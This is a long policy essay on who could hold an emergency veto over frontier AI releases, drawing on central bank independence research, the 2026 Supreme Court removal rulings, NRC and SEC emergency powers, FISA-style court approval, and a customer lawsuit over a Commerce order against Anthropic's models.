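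The public's payoff, averaged over good and bad years, is −1.5 under the government and 0.09 under this official. The best official for this economy has a = 5, which gives the public 0.10. An official with a = 20 gives it 0.04, and one who never allows inflation gives it 0. If the shocks were larger, with b at 0 or 4, the best a would fall to 2. Rogoff reached the same general conclusion, that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

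An AI safety body could be too strict in the same way, for example by holding back a model that network defenders urgently needed during an attack.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a remedy that avoids this drawback. The government appoints an official with ordinary preferences and sets an inflation target that is lower than the rate it wants by the amount of the known bias. In the example, an official with a = 1 and a target of −2 would produce inflation of −1 in good years and 1 in bad years. The public's average payoff would be 0.5, five times what the best strict official achieves. The remedy works only because everyone can measure inflation and see whether the official hit the target.

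### Does independence lower inflation?

Researchers compare central banks by scoring each one on its legal charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes one index made up of eight yes-or-no questions about political independence, such as whether the head's term is longer than five years and whether the bank can act without the government's approval. The US Federal Reserve, or Fed, scored five out of eight, and the German and Dutch central banks scored six.

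Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries using average inflation from 1955 to 1988 (reproduced in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*). Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment.

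Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s the United States lost output worth 16.2% of a year's GDP to cut inflation by 8.8 percentage points. Germany, whose central bank was the model of independence, lost 21.2% to cut it by about 6 points. The two countries faced different conditions, and German wage bargaining may explain part of the gap, but the comparison does not suggest that a trusted central bank can reduce inflation with little lost output.

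Later studies cover far more countries. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, scores central bank laws in 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 on the governor's job security, the bank's objectives, who sets policy and whether the bank must lend to the government. The countries missing from earlier datasets tended to have less independent banks. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that moving from low to high independence cut inflation by about 1 percentage point in autocracies and about 6 points in full democracies.

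None of this settles whether independence causes low inflation, because a society that hates inflation may choose both an independent central bank and the policies that keep prices stable. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, attributes much of this pattern to the financial industry, arguing that banks lose money from inflation and lobby for a central bank that will resist it. *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate* (2022) accepts that countries do not adopt independence at random, but its preliminary results still support an effect on inflation in both rich and developing countries. The size of that effect remains disputed, especially for developing countries.

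The effect of a central bank independence law also depends on the country's political system. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, found that central bank reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries with a middling level of checks on politicians. Countries with strong checks had little inflation to reduce, and where checks were weak, politicians could ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that governments often adopted independence as part of a wider package against inflation, so the effect of independence alone is hard to isolate.

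They also describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool use another. Government spending rose in Colombia and Argentina after both countries made their central banks independent in the early 1990s. A president who could not influence an AI safety body might turn back to export controls or private requests. This risk is another reason to keep the FRONTIER Act's ban on other federal routes to a veto.

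Researchers disagree about which part of central bank independence matters most. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the rules on lending to the government explained most of the results in rich countries, and that insulating the board from politics had a negligible effect. *When Central Banks Buy Bonds*, a later speech by Posen, names two features that predict inflation: whether the government can dismiss the governor without cause, and whether it can force the bank to buy its bonds. Both accounts treat the power to refuse to finance the government as essential.

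An AI safety body would need an equivalent power to refuse. If a model may go on sale once the body misses its deadline, as in OpenAI's proposed framework, a government could get models released by cutting the body's budget until it missed its deadlines. Fixed terms for its members would not prevent that. The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal also partly determine how far Congress could protect those members from dismissal.

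### Nixon's 160 meetings

Presidents can influence a protected official without dismissing anyone. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 personal contacts with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts in less than six years, compared with Bill Clinton's 6 in eight years.

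Nixon appointed Arthur Burns, a friend and former White House adviser, to chair the Fed in 1970. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped "he will conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed". Nixon blamed tight money for his 1960 election defeat and wanted looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. He and Burns were in contact 34 times in the second half of 1971. Burns wrote in his diary that the president had sent him a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply.

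A president may call the Fed's chair for advice during a recession, so a count of meetings alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore built a statistical model of the economy and looked for episodes in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up, requiring the model to treat late 1971 as one of them. He estimates that half of Nixon's level of pressure, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, with no reliable gain in output or employment.

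Drechsel's method assumes that pressure pushes prices up, so the data can show only how large and lasting the rise is and whether the economy gains anything. He got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. How far Burns gave in is also uncertain. Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun", and some historians think Burns simply believed that trade unions caused inflation.

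The votes of Burns's colleagues are some evidence that pressure swayed him, though. Between his appointment and Nixon's re-election, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. Those members saw the problem but were outvoted. If pressure did sway Burns, legal independence and a committee were not enough to protect policy from it, because a persuadable chair could still lead the majority.

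An AI safety body could make such pressure easier to detect by publishing a log of every contact between its members and the White House, other departments and the companies. Burns's diary became public only in 2008, thirty years after he left the Fed. The phone calls that preceded the order against Anthropic became public through leaks. Publishing contacts within days might reduce confidence in some of the body's decisions, since Drechsel finds that pressure on the Fed raises inflation more when newspapers report it. But companies and voters would have good reason to be less confident in a release that followed six calls from the president.

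### The Fed's own emergency power

Congress gave the Fed an emergency lending power in July 1932, after thousands of American banks had failed and many of the survivors had become cautious about lending (Wheelock, *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*). Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to individuals and ordinary companies, not just banks, in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve's published text requires at least five governors on the seven-seat board to vote in favour. The power had been dormant for more than seven decades when the Fed turned to it in the financial crisis of 2008 (Sastry, 2018).

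In 2010, Congress limited the Fed's power to make emergency loans. The Fed now needs the Treasury Secretary's approval to set up an emergency lending programme, and the programme must be open to a broad group of borrowers, so the Fed cannot use it to rescue a single failing company. The Fed can change interest rates without asking the Treasury. The difference makes sense because an interest rate applies to the whole economy, while an emergency loan puts public money at risk to help particular borrowers.

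An emergency order against an AI model also singles out one company, which is a fair argument for involving an elected government. But the Treasury Secretary can block a Fed loan by refusing to sign and cannot force the Fed to make one. Requiring the Commerce Secretary's signature to halt a model would similarly protect companies from false alarms, but it would not help if the AI safety body missed a real danger. A president who wanted a model released could also block a halt by telling the Secretary not to sign.

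Section 13(3)'s trigger, "unusual and exigent" circumstances, is vague, and the EU's judges would probably have found it no better than the French decree's "national interest". One advantage of the vagueness is that a phrase from 1932 still fitted a crisis in 2008. Requiring the votes of five governors partly makes up for the vagueness, since one official cannot decide alone that circumstances are unusual.

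### Is the pressure to release like the pressure to inflate?

Governments have similar reasons to go easy on AI companies. A new model brings growth and prestige quickly, while a catastrophe is uncertain and may happen under a later government. Trump and Speaker Johnson have argued against restrictions by pointing to America's lead over China.

Barro and Gordon's problem with promises can also arise with an AI veto. Suppose a government announces in January that it will block any model that gives the public a certain hacking ability. By June, a company has spent billions of dollars on such a model and a Chinese competitor is a few weeks behind. Blocking the model then looks far more expensive than it did in January. Companies that expect the government to give in have less reason to pay for safeguards early. An independent body could make the January promise more believable, because its members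 would not face re-election.

But the most attractive result of Barro and Gordon's model does not apply to frontier AI. In their model, the public loses little when the government is bound to keep inflation low, because inflation that everyone expects brings no benefit. A useful AI model is still useful when everyone expected its release, so the public loses something of value whenever a safety body blocks one by mistake.

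The closest parallel in AI is the race between countries. If the United States allows risky models to stay ahead and China does the same, neither gains a lead and both face more danger. An American safety body can't solve that problem because it can bind the US government but not China's.

Political pressure on AI can also go in either direction, whereas presidents who lean on a central bank nearly always want lower interest rates. The Trump administration resisted anything like a licence in May 2026, then shut down two models in June. A government may want to rush out a friendly company's model and hold back a critic's. Appointing strict members, as Rogoff would, corrects only for a bias towards release and could make unfair shutdowns more common. Secure terms and a ban on instructions from ministers would help against both kinds of pressure.

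A safety body would also have weaker allies than a central bank. Posen argues that independence lasts only when a powerful group is ready to defend it, and that bankers do this because they want stable prices. The best-organised group in AI is the developers, who mostly want to release their models. Posen also expects banks to defend a central bank less firmly if it supervises them, and an AI safety body would always regulate the companies that understood its work best. Insurers, hospitals and banks that fear cyberattacks might defend the safety body, but many of them are also customers who want the newest model.

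### Judging a body without an inflation rate

Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether a central bank is doing its job. A year without an AI catastrophe could mean that a safety body blocked the right models or that no model was dangerous. People would see the body's false alarms in lost sales and angry customers, but they wouldn't see the disasters it prevented. If a model the body had approved caused a disaster, its members might spend the next few years blocking almost everything.

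The body's performance could be partly measured. Before each decision, it could record what it expects outside testers to find, and later publish how often it was right. It could also keep testing models after release and count the jailbreaks its first tests missed. These measures would show whether the body understands the models, but not whether it has set the right level of caution.

How cautious a veto holder should be is a political choice. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose what to aim for, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to get there. New Zealand's central bank chose its own methods, but its contract with the government described its goals precisely. Debelle and Fischer recommend a clear mandate and accountability, because elected governments have to answer for the trade-off between inflation and recession.

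Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out broader conditions in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. He would give power to officials whom voters can't remove only if legislators can state the goal, the public broadly agrees on it, and politicians would struggle to stick to it themselves. The officials' tools should be likely to work, outside experts should be able to judge the results, and the legislature should be able to supervise them. The officials should not make major decisions about society's values or about who gains and loses.

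The goal of preventing mass deaths easily meets Tucker's condition about public agreement. The body's tools work on hosted models but hardly at all on published weights, and many of the people who could judge its decisions work for the companies it would regulate. Tucker's condition about values is the hardest to meet. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research or a lead over China, and a safety body that made this choice would be doing the legislature's job.

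Congress could mostly settle in the statute how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act sets a minimum size for the disaster but requires only a "foreseeable" and "material" risk of one. An official could read that as one chance in a hundred or one in a million. If the law specified a probability, or the test results that count as sufficient evidence, an independent body would judge only whether a model met that standard.

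Elected politicians could also keep the final say, with a penalty for using it. Debelle and Fischer mention a proposal by the economist Susanne Lohmann to let the government overrule a strict central banker if it accepts such a penalty. The banker then resists in ordinary times and gives way when a shock is large enough that the government would accept the penalty. For an AI veto, the penalty could be having to overrule the body publicly and under the president's own name, as with a delegate. A president would rarely do this for a favoured company's product launch, but might do it during a cyberattack, when defenders needed the blocked model. The override should apply only to hosted models, whose release is reversible.

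## Can an independent commission hold the veto, and act in time?

When Congress has wanted a regulator to keep some distance from the president, it has usually created a commission. The best-known example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and misleading advertising. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes its design. The president appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent, they serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The law let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

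This structure could help an AI veto. A president who waited for seats to fall vacant would fill about three of the five in a four-year term. The party limit leaves room for members from outside the president's party, who would see the test results and could publish a dissent. But the slow turnover and the party limit both depend on the rule restricting dismissals, because a president who can dismiss members at will can empty their seats early. The Supreme Court struck down that rule for the FTC on 29 June 2026.

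### Slaughter's dismissal

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Franklin Roosevelt had fired a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, for similar reasons in 1933. After Humphrey died, the Supreme Court ruled for his estate in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and so exercised none of the president's executive power. Congress relied on that ruling for ninety years.

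In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. He counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules, enforcing the law through its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court. He noted that the FTC could make a company obey an order, under threat of fines, before the case reached a court. An emergency veto over AI would work the same way, so the ruling would almost certainly apply to any federal commission that held one.

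Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Congress had built such bodies under more than a dozen presidents, none of whom had vetoed one, and that companies had made plans expecting some decisions not to depend on political favour. Roberts replied that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to answer to Congress instead, and that voters should know whom to blame. For an AI veto, Roberts's argument is strongest after a missed danger, when people would want to know who let the model through, while Sotomayor's is strongest after a false alarm against a company that the president dislikes.

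Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the president can now use commissions' powers to make rules and judge cases. Congress had given commissions those powers perhaps because it thought the president could not use them. One of Gorsuch's examples was the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who objected in 2025 to a late-night host's remarks and told broadcasters that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The head of a commission that could switch off AI models could say the same to a developer.

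The case concerned only the FTC. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar removal protections at dozens of other bodies appear to be on "precarious legal footing". The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) is more definite and lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) among the bodies whose members the president can now dismiss. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

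Others expect little to change. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that presidents already steered commissions by choosing their members and leaders. This is a fair point about ordinary policy, which a president can shift over several years as seats fall vacant, but a much weaker one about an emergency veto. Waiting for a vacancy would have been too slow for a president who objected to a halt, but he can now dismiss the members who voted for it the day after the vote.

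### What the Court decided about Lisa Cook

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office. In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour of the accusation appearing online, Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he wrote to her that he was dismissing her for cause. Her term runs to 2038, and no president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. A judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

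The majority refused in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), but it did not make a final judgment on the dismissal. Roberts decided only that the government was unlikely to win with the arguments it had made. He held that courts can review whether a president had cause, and that a judge can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. He did not fully define "cause", but said it must meet a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

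The Court decided the case on procedure. The law gives governors a fixed term and allows their removal only for cause. Roberts read this as entitling Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and Trump's post gave her none of these. Trump may try again to remove her after hearing her side. The Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the alleged fraud would justify removing her.

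The majority also held that the Fed's protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. Roberts wrote that the founding generation kept the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, out of the president's control, and that their successors did the same for the Second Bank. The Fed, he wrote, continues that tradition. He added in a footnote that he was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

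The four dissenters disagreed with the majority for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the fraud allegation was sufficient cause and, if the Court had to decide the point, that the protection was unconstitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, would have ruled months earlier on the two questions the trial judge had answered, and would have let the dismissal take effect. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also thought the majority had decided far too much too soon.

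### Do the two rulings conflict?

Barrett had accepted the general rule by joining the majority in Slaughter's case, but she wrote that the Cook ruling was "in serious tension" with it. Roberts had said in Slaughter that an agency that carries out the law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Fed regulates private banks and can seek fines of up to $1 million a day. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception, and whether all the Fed's regulatory powers were connected closely enough to monetary policy.

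Sotomayor, who voted to protect both women, asked why the Court should protect only the function of managing money if the founders knew that politics could corrupt some government functions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a mainly practical answer, that the Fed's independence had long been settled and unsettling it could harm the economy. He and Roberts were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

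Barrett's charge is hard to answer if the test is what an agency does, because the Fed gives orders to private companies much as the FTC does. The majority relied on the Fed's historical origins instead, so comparing a safety body to a central bank has limited legal value, however good the economic evidence for independence may be. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says the Fed is the only exception so far, and that the Court might look for other founding-era examples when it considers new ones. That approach would probably not help a safety body, because nobody in 1791 regulated anything much like a frontier model.

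### What the United States could still build

Congress can still create a commission whose members the president may dismiss at will. This would have some advantages over a single Secretary, because several people would see the evidence and a dissenting member could warn the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has never had a written rule against dismissal, and Gorsuch noted that this had generally not prevented it from being independent. But the Congressional Research Service reports that Trump has dismissed dozens of commissioners, so custom offers little protection. An article in The Bulwark urged senators not to give the SEC and another market regulator authority over contested questions about digital assets without first changing the law.

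The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority with at least one vote from the minority party, though either could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A quorum rule for an AI veto could also help a president who wants a dangerous model released. If three of the five members had to be present to order a halt, the president could disable the veto by dismissing three. To prevent this, the statute would have to let the remaining members act.

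Giving the veto to the Fed would be one way to claim the Fed's protection, but the footnote in Cook's case is close to a warning against it. Building AI models has no direct connection with interest rates. The Fed might be able to tell the banks it supervises to stop using a model with a serious security flaw, since that is close to its current work, but this would not stop the model's release. Holding the veto could also damage the Fed, because every dispute over a halted model would give politicians another reason to attack it.

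A more promising route is to protect the testers from dismissal, rather than the official who gives the order. Roberts repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress legislate. Congress could therefore set up a protected body to test frontier models and report back, and leave the veto with an official whom the president can dismiss. The president could ignore an unfavourable report, but could not dismiss the testers or keep the report from Congress. The plan would be at legal risk if the testers could fine a company for refusing them access to a model, because a court might call that enforcement. Roberts also left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) asks whether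 their independence can survive.

The rulings concern the president's power over federal officials, so a state could still give a veto to a commission whose members the governor can't dismiss at will, if the state's constitution allows it. California would be the obvious candidate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. But a state order would cover only a company's business in that state, and the company could block users there and carry on elsewhere. State officials would also lack the classified test results that the National Security Agency holds. Most importantly, Congress can override state AI laws, as the Senate draft would.

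The last possibility is a body outside government. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* calls the ruling an opportunity because no federal agency was ever really independent. A president can't dismiss the staff of a private organisation. Some states have begun to use such organisations. According to Lawfare, Illinois was the first to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations.

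These bodies inspect companies but do not hold a veto. US courts have long been wary of laws that let private bodies regulate other companies without supervision by a public agency, and that supervision would again give the president influence over the veto. A private veto would therefore have to rest on a contract, such as one in which cloud providers refuse to host a model that the verifier has rejected. Developers could avoid the veto by changing providers, and they would be most tempted to do so when a valuable model had failed its tests. Lawfare also notes that credit rating agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and warns of "safetywashing", in which a weak auditor's approval makes a developer look safer than it is.

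### The European Commission

The EU avoided this problem by giving the European Commission the power to withdraw a model. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national leader can dismiss them. The European Parliament can force out the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can make an individual member resign. Apart from the Fed's governors, few American regulators now have comparable protection.

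But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements with Washington and promotes European AI companies. It might hesitate to withdraw an American model during tariff talks, and if it did, Washington might accuse it of protectionism. A specialist agency would have fewer such conflicts, and EU law allows one to hold an emergency power if the terms are narrow enough. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the right of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling, which means betting that a price will fall, in emergencies. The judges relied on the precise conditions that limited the agency's discretion.

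### Who can act tonight

American commissions with emergency powers let someone act before the members vote. This largely avoids the delay of meeting and voting, which gives commissions their reputation for being slow.

| Emergency power | Who can act first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| NRC order that takes effect immediately | Senior staff | Until the agency lifts it or sets it aside |
| NRC response to an emergency at a licensed plant | The chair | As long as the emergency |
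| SEC suspension of trading in one security | One commissioner on duty | Up to ten business days |
| SEC halt to trading across the market | Nobody alone; the president must confirm that he does not disapprove | Up to 90 days |

A company that receives an NRC order can normally challenge it before it takes effect. The NRC's rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, allow an order to bind at once if "public health, safety, or interest so requires" or if the violation was wilful, and the order must state the reasons. According to a staff e-mail from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001), the rules of the time let a company argue that such an order rested on mere suspicion instead of adequate evidence, but the order stayed in force while a hearing board considered the argument. A board ruling against the order had no effect until the commissioners had acted on it.

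This lets the regulator act fast, but the person subject to the order can wait years for a ruling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) gives the example of David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The agency barred him from the industry for five years in January 2006, and the commissioners ruled on his case in 2010, more than four years into the ban. The 2015 rule clarified who has to prove what at such a hearing and whether the presiding officer can call live witnesses, but it did not suspend orders during a challenge. A software company that had to wait even four months would probably lose most of its customers.

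The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares without warning if it thinks investors need protection, but only for ten business days. It once kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing a new order each time the last ran out. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* that it could not extend a suspension this way on the same facts. Under the same limits, Lutnick's June order would have run out on 29 June, a day before he lifted it, and he would have needed new evidence to issue another.

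During the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, the NRC's five commissioners struggled to agree on advice about evacuating people. A reorganisation plan the next year let the chair act alone in an emergency at a licensed plant and report to the other commissioners afterwards. A chair can use such a power more broadly than intended. When Chairman Gregory Jaczko used it after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, critics objected that the plan covered only facilities the NRC regulates.

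An AI commission could therefore act within hours if the law let one member order a short halt. Choosing that member is harder. The president chooses the chairs of the NRC and the SEC, and after Slaughter he can probably dismiss the other members too, so giving the power to the chair comes close to giving it to the president. The SEC's duty officer is a safer model, because commissioners take turns in the role and their colleagues review what they have done. A president who wanted to prevent a halt would then have to control every member in the rotation.

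### Capture and the shortage of experts

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the industry it oversees. Fixed terms and party balance don't prevent this. Gorsuch wrote that Humphrey, whose case protected commissioners for ninety years, owed his job partly to party loyalty and perhaps partly to his close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

A regulator can be captured without being bribed. The 2001 e-mail about immediate orders concerned possible cracks around the control rods of nuclear reactors. That autumn NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the staff let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The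 NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The agency had the legal power to act at once, inspectors based at the plant and staff who understood reactors, but it still missed the danger.

An AI commission would have fewer experts than the companies it oversees, because developers can pay far more than the government. Borrowed staff and computing power, like those Anthropic promised in June, would ease the shortage, but the commission would then depend on a company whose products it might have to stop.

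Mukunda (2026), who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks AI companies should want a strong, expert and insulated regulator, because the public distrusts them and they have no long-term future without regulation. He urges them to use their money and political influence to strengthen the government's capabilities. His argument holds for the industry as a whole, but each company would still gain from a lenient decision about its own model, and would share the harm from lost trust with its competitors.

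The NRC's approach could partly solve the staffing problem. It recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, and keeps resident inspectors at each plant. An AI commission could charge developers similar fees and place its own testers inside the largest laboratories, where they would also see models used only internally. Inspectors who work in one place for years may become friendly with the people they watch, so the NRC moves its inspectors to new sites. Fees would not fully secure the commission's funding, because Congress would still control how much it could spend.

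Slaughter could increase or reduce the risk of capture. A president can now remove a commissioner who has grown too close to a developer without having to prove misconduct. But a developer that wants a halt lifted no longer has to win over several commissioners. It can try to persuade the president, as Boeing's chief executive did when he phoned Trump about the 737 MAX.

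## Could a court hold the veto?

The ruling in Slaughter's case left federal judges among the few powerful American officials a president cannot dismiss. They serve for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Senator Ted Cruz, who was helping to draft the Senate's AI bill in the autumn, has said he prefers "independent judges". That could mean a judge must agree before a model goes offline, or only that a judge hears the company's complaint afterwards.

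Under a middle course, an official acts at once, but the order needs a judge's approval by a deadline. The choice among these arrangements matters most while the judge is still deciding and when nobody goes to court.

| What the court does | While the judge is deciding | If nobody goes to court |
|---|---|---|
| Decides first, when an agency sues | The model stays available | The model stays available |
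| Confirms an official's order by a deadline | The halt stands until the deadline | The halt lapses |
| Reviews an order if someone challenges it | The halt usually stands | The halt stands |

### Suing to stop a release

An agency that has to sue would begin by asking for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the judge can hold a proper hearing. The agency must show that it will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that this harm outweighs the harm to the developer, and that the order serves the public interest.

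A judge can order an emergency halt within hours. Federal court rules allow the judge to do this before hearing from the developer, if sworn evidence clearly shows that the harm would occur before a hearing could be held and the government's lawyers explain why they gave no notice. Such an order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it for another 14 for good cause, and the developer can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. A longer halt needs a preliminary injunction, which the judge grants only after hearing both sides.

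Today the government would fail at the first step. To show that it will probably win, it must point to a law that forbids what the developer is doing, and no federal statute forbids releasing a model simply because it is dangerous. Congress would have to pass one first.

A court exercised this kind of veto over nuclear secrets in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act let the government ask a court to stop the disclosure. Judge Robert Warren issued a restraining order in early March and a preliminary injunction later that month. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

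Warren acted fast and weighed the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real danger, which is what an AI veto requires. But his order bound only one magazine, and it became useless once someone else published similar information. A court order against one developer would be just as useless if a comparable model were already free to download. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would also argue that the weights are protected speech, and the courts have not settled that question.

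Congress could let more people apply, within limits, so that one agency's failure to apply does not end the matter. A private citizen would have to show a concrete and imminent injury of her own, which is difficult when the feared cyberattack has not happened. A testing body whose members the president can't dismiss probably couldn't sue, because Roberts counted suing companies in federal court as executive power. State attorneys general are a better choice because they do not work for the president and Congress already lets them enforce several federal consumer laws.

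### Seven days to persuade a judge

American surveillance law has used a middle course for decades, in which an official can act first but must then get a court's approval. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it can tap the phone of a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the tap first if they reasonably conclude that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must inform a judge at that moment, personally or through a deputy, and apply for an order within seven days. The tap must end if the judge refuses or the seven days pass without an order. After a refusal, the government generally cannot use what it heard.

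Under this rule, Lutnick would have had to tell a judge about his letter to Anthropic on the evening he sent it and win approval by 19 June. By then he would have needed written evidence, not just the verbal evidence Anthropic said it had received.

The surveillance court's record is a warning, though. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused 11 of more than 33,000 applications. The judges were less passive than that suggests, since the court reported in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially during its review. But they normally hear only from the government, because a suspected spy can't know about the case. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved.

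Unlike the target of a wiretap, an AI developer would know about the order and could respond to it, which should make a judge's approval a stronger safeguard. But a wrongful halt is harder to remedy than a wrongful wiretap, because a judge can keep recordings out of evidence but can't bring back a developer's customers. Congress could offer compensation, but that would make officials slower to act on a real danger.

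The seven-day limit was 24 hours when Congress set it in 1978. Congress extended it to 72 hours after the attacks of September 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Officials would probably press for similar extensions to a deadline in an AI law.

Anthropic's framework lists a version of this arrangement as an option, and it would make the judge's task easier in one respect. Three of the four violations that would let the agency act concern missing reports or a poor evaluation, which a judge could check within a week from documents and sworn statements. For the fourth, a finding of significant catastrophic risk, the judge would check what the assessment had found, not whether it was right.

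Another of the framework's options would make the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have asked in June why GPT-5.5 stayed online when it had found the same flaws as Fable. Judges are used to comparing how officials treat similar cases, and could do so here without deciding how dangerous either model was.

### The customer who sued

No law required Lutnick to go to a judge, so a court could examine his order only if someone sued. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have covered them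 even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which is close to the wording of the legal test. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under three laws: the 2018 export control act, a law on emergency economic powers, and the general statute on agency decisions. The department is exempt from most of that last statute, which would have been an obstacle to the claim.

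Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question, and Commerce's theory that using a hosted model counts as an export remains untested.

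Legion might have been able to continue its case. Federal courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception for government actions that end too quickly for a ruling and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. An 18-day shutdown is easily short enough. Proving that Legion would be shut down again is harder, and a company that has its software back has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

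Anthropic had far more at stake and stayed out of the case. When The Next Web asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company negotiating for the return of its models has a good reason not to sue the officials who can return them. If a law relies on companies to bring challenges, some unlawful orders will therefore go unchallenged, including ones that officials use to extract concessions.

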